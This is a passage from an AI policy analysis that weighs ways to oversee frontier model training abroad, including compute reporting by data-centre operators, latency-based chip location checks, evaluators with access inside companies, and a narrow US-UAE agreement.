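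The November 2026 rule requires data centres to check whether customers have Chinese owners, including indirect ones. It does not require reports on training runs by customers without Chinese owners. An operator in Johor therefore has to find out whether Alibaba owns a customer, directly or indirectly, but does not have to find out whether a customer without Chinese owners is training a frontier model.

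Customers worry about privacy and trade secrets, but reports could give only the customer's name, the number of chips and the duration of the work. Performing 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month, and an operator could hardly overlook a customer of that size. Ansari thinks privacy is a harder problem for inference, where monitoring would involve individual users' requests.

Reporting by operators works less well when the developer runs its own data centre, as Google and SpaceXAI do, because the developer would then be reporting on itself. G42 would be in the same position in Abu Dhabi. A developer could also spread its work among several operators, so regulators in different countries would have to compare their reports.

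### Checking where chips are

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Because the signals can travel no faster than light in optical fibre, a chip whose answer arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got such an answer, the chip could not be in China, because a signal to the nearest part of China and back would take about 19 milliseconds. The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, or another machine could answer for it.

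Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, optional for customers, that could show which country a chip was in. None of the US export rules described above requires it. Some buyers suspect that such features could let the US government spy on them or disable their chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over similar suspicions about its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied them.

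A narrow design could address part of that concern by sending only a signed reply. But a chip can be in its licensed location and still be used to train a dangerous model. Location checks would mainly help regulators identify which country's authorities to contact. Belfield also describes a proposal to send messages to random chips and treat late replies as a sign of an undeclared training run. That would come closer to monitoring training, but it would need the operator's cooperation and probably inspections to check the chips for tampering.

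### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model from the developer's offices, so it matters little to them whether the chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Some developers already allow this by agreement. The Commission can go further and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, as Christoph explains.

Voluntary evaluators depend on the company's permission and may see only what it chooses to show them. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but regulators would still need enough qualified people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model-evaluation unit has 36 staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a European policy group, to increase the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

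In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Evaluators inside companies could check the test results well, but to check computing use they would also need records from the operator.

This remedy would improve oversight of OpenAI more than the other remedies would, wherever OpenAI trained its models, but it would not improve oversight of G42 unless G42 or the Emirati government agreed to it.

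### Agreements between governments

Only the host country can let foreign inspectors into a data centre, so some problems need an agreement with that country. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections in November, according to Uuk. Neither the board nor the pact exists yet. Belfield's more ambitious plan includes an international agency that would eventually inspect data centres too, supported by a registry of advanced chips and random audits.

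Belfield accepts that such institutions could take years or decades to build. The countries that most need inspecting also have the least reason to join. Technical monitoring will not remove the need for their consent. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor and control the use of finished models and found none adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

Two governments can reach a much narrower agreement much sooner. The United States and the UAE already have an agreement on AI and chips. They could add a duty to report serious incidents within hours, a contact on each side with the authority to have a training run suspended, and visits by evaluators to the largest sites. The UAE might refuse. It might also accept and then withhold information about a company that its own national security adviser chairs, but American officials would still have an agreed contact to call.
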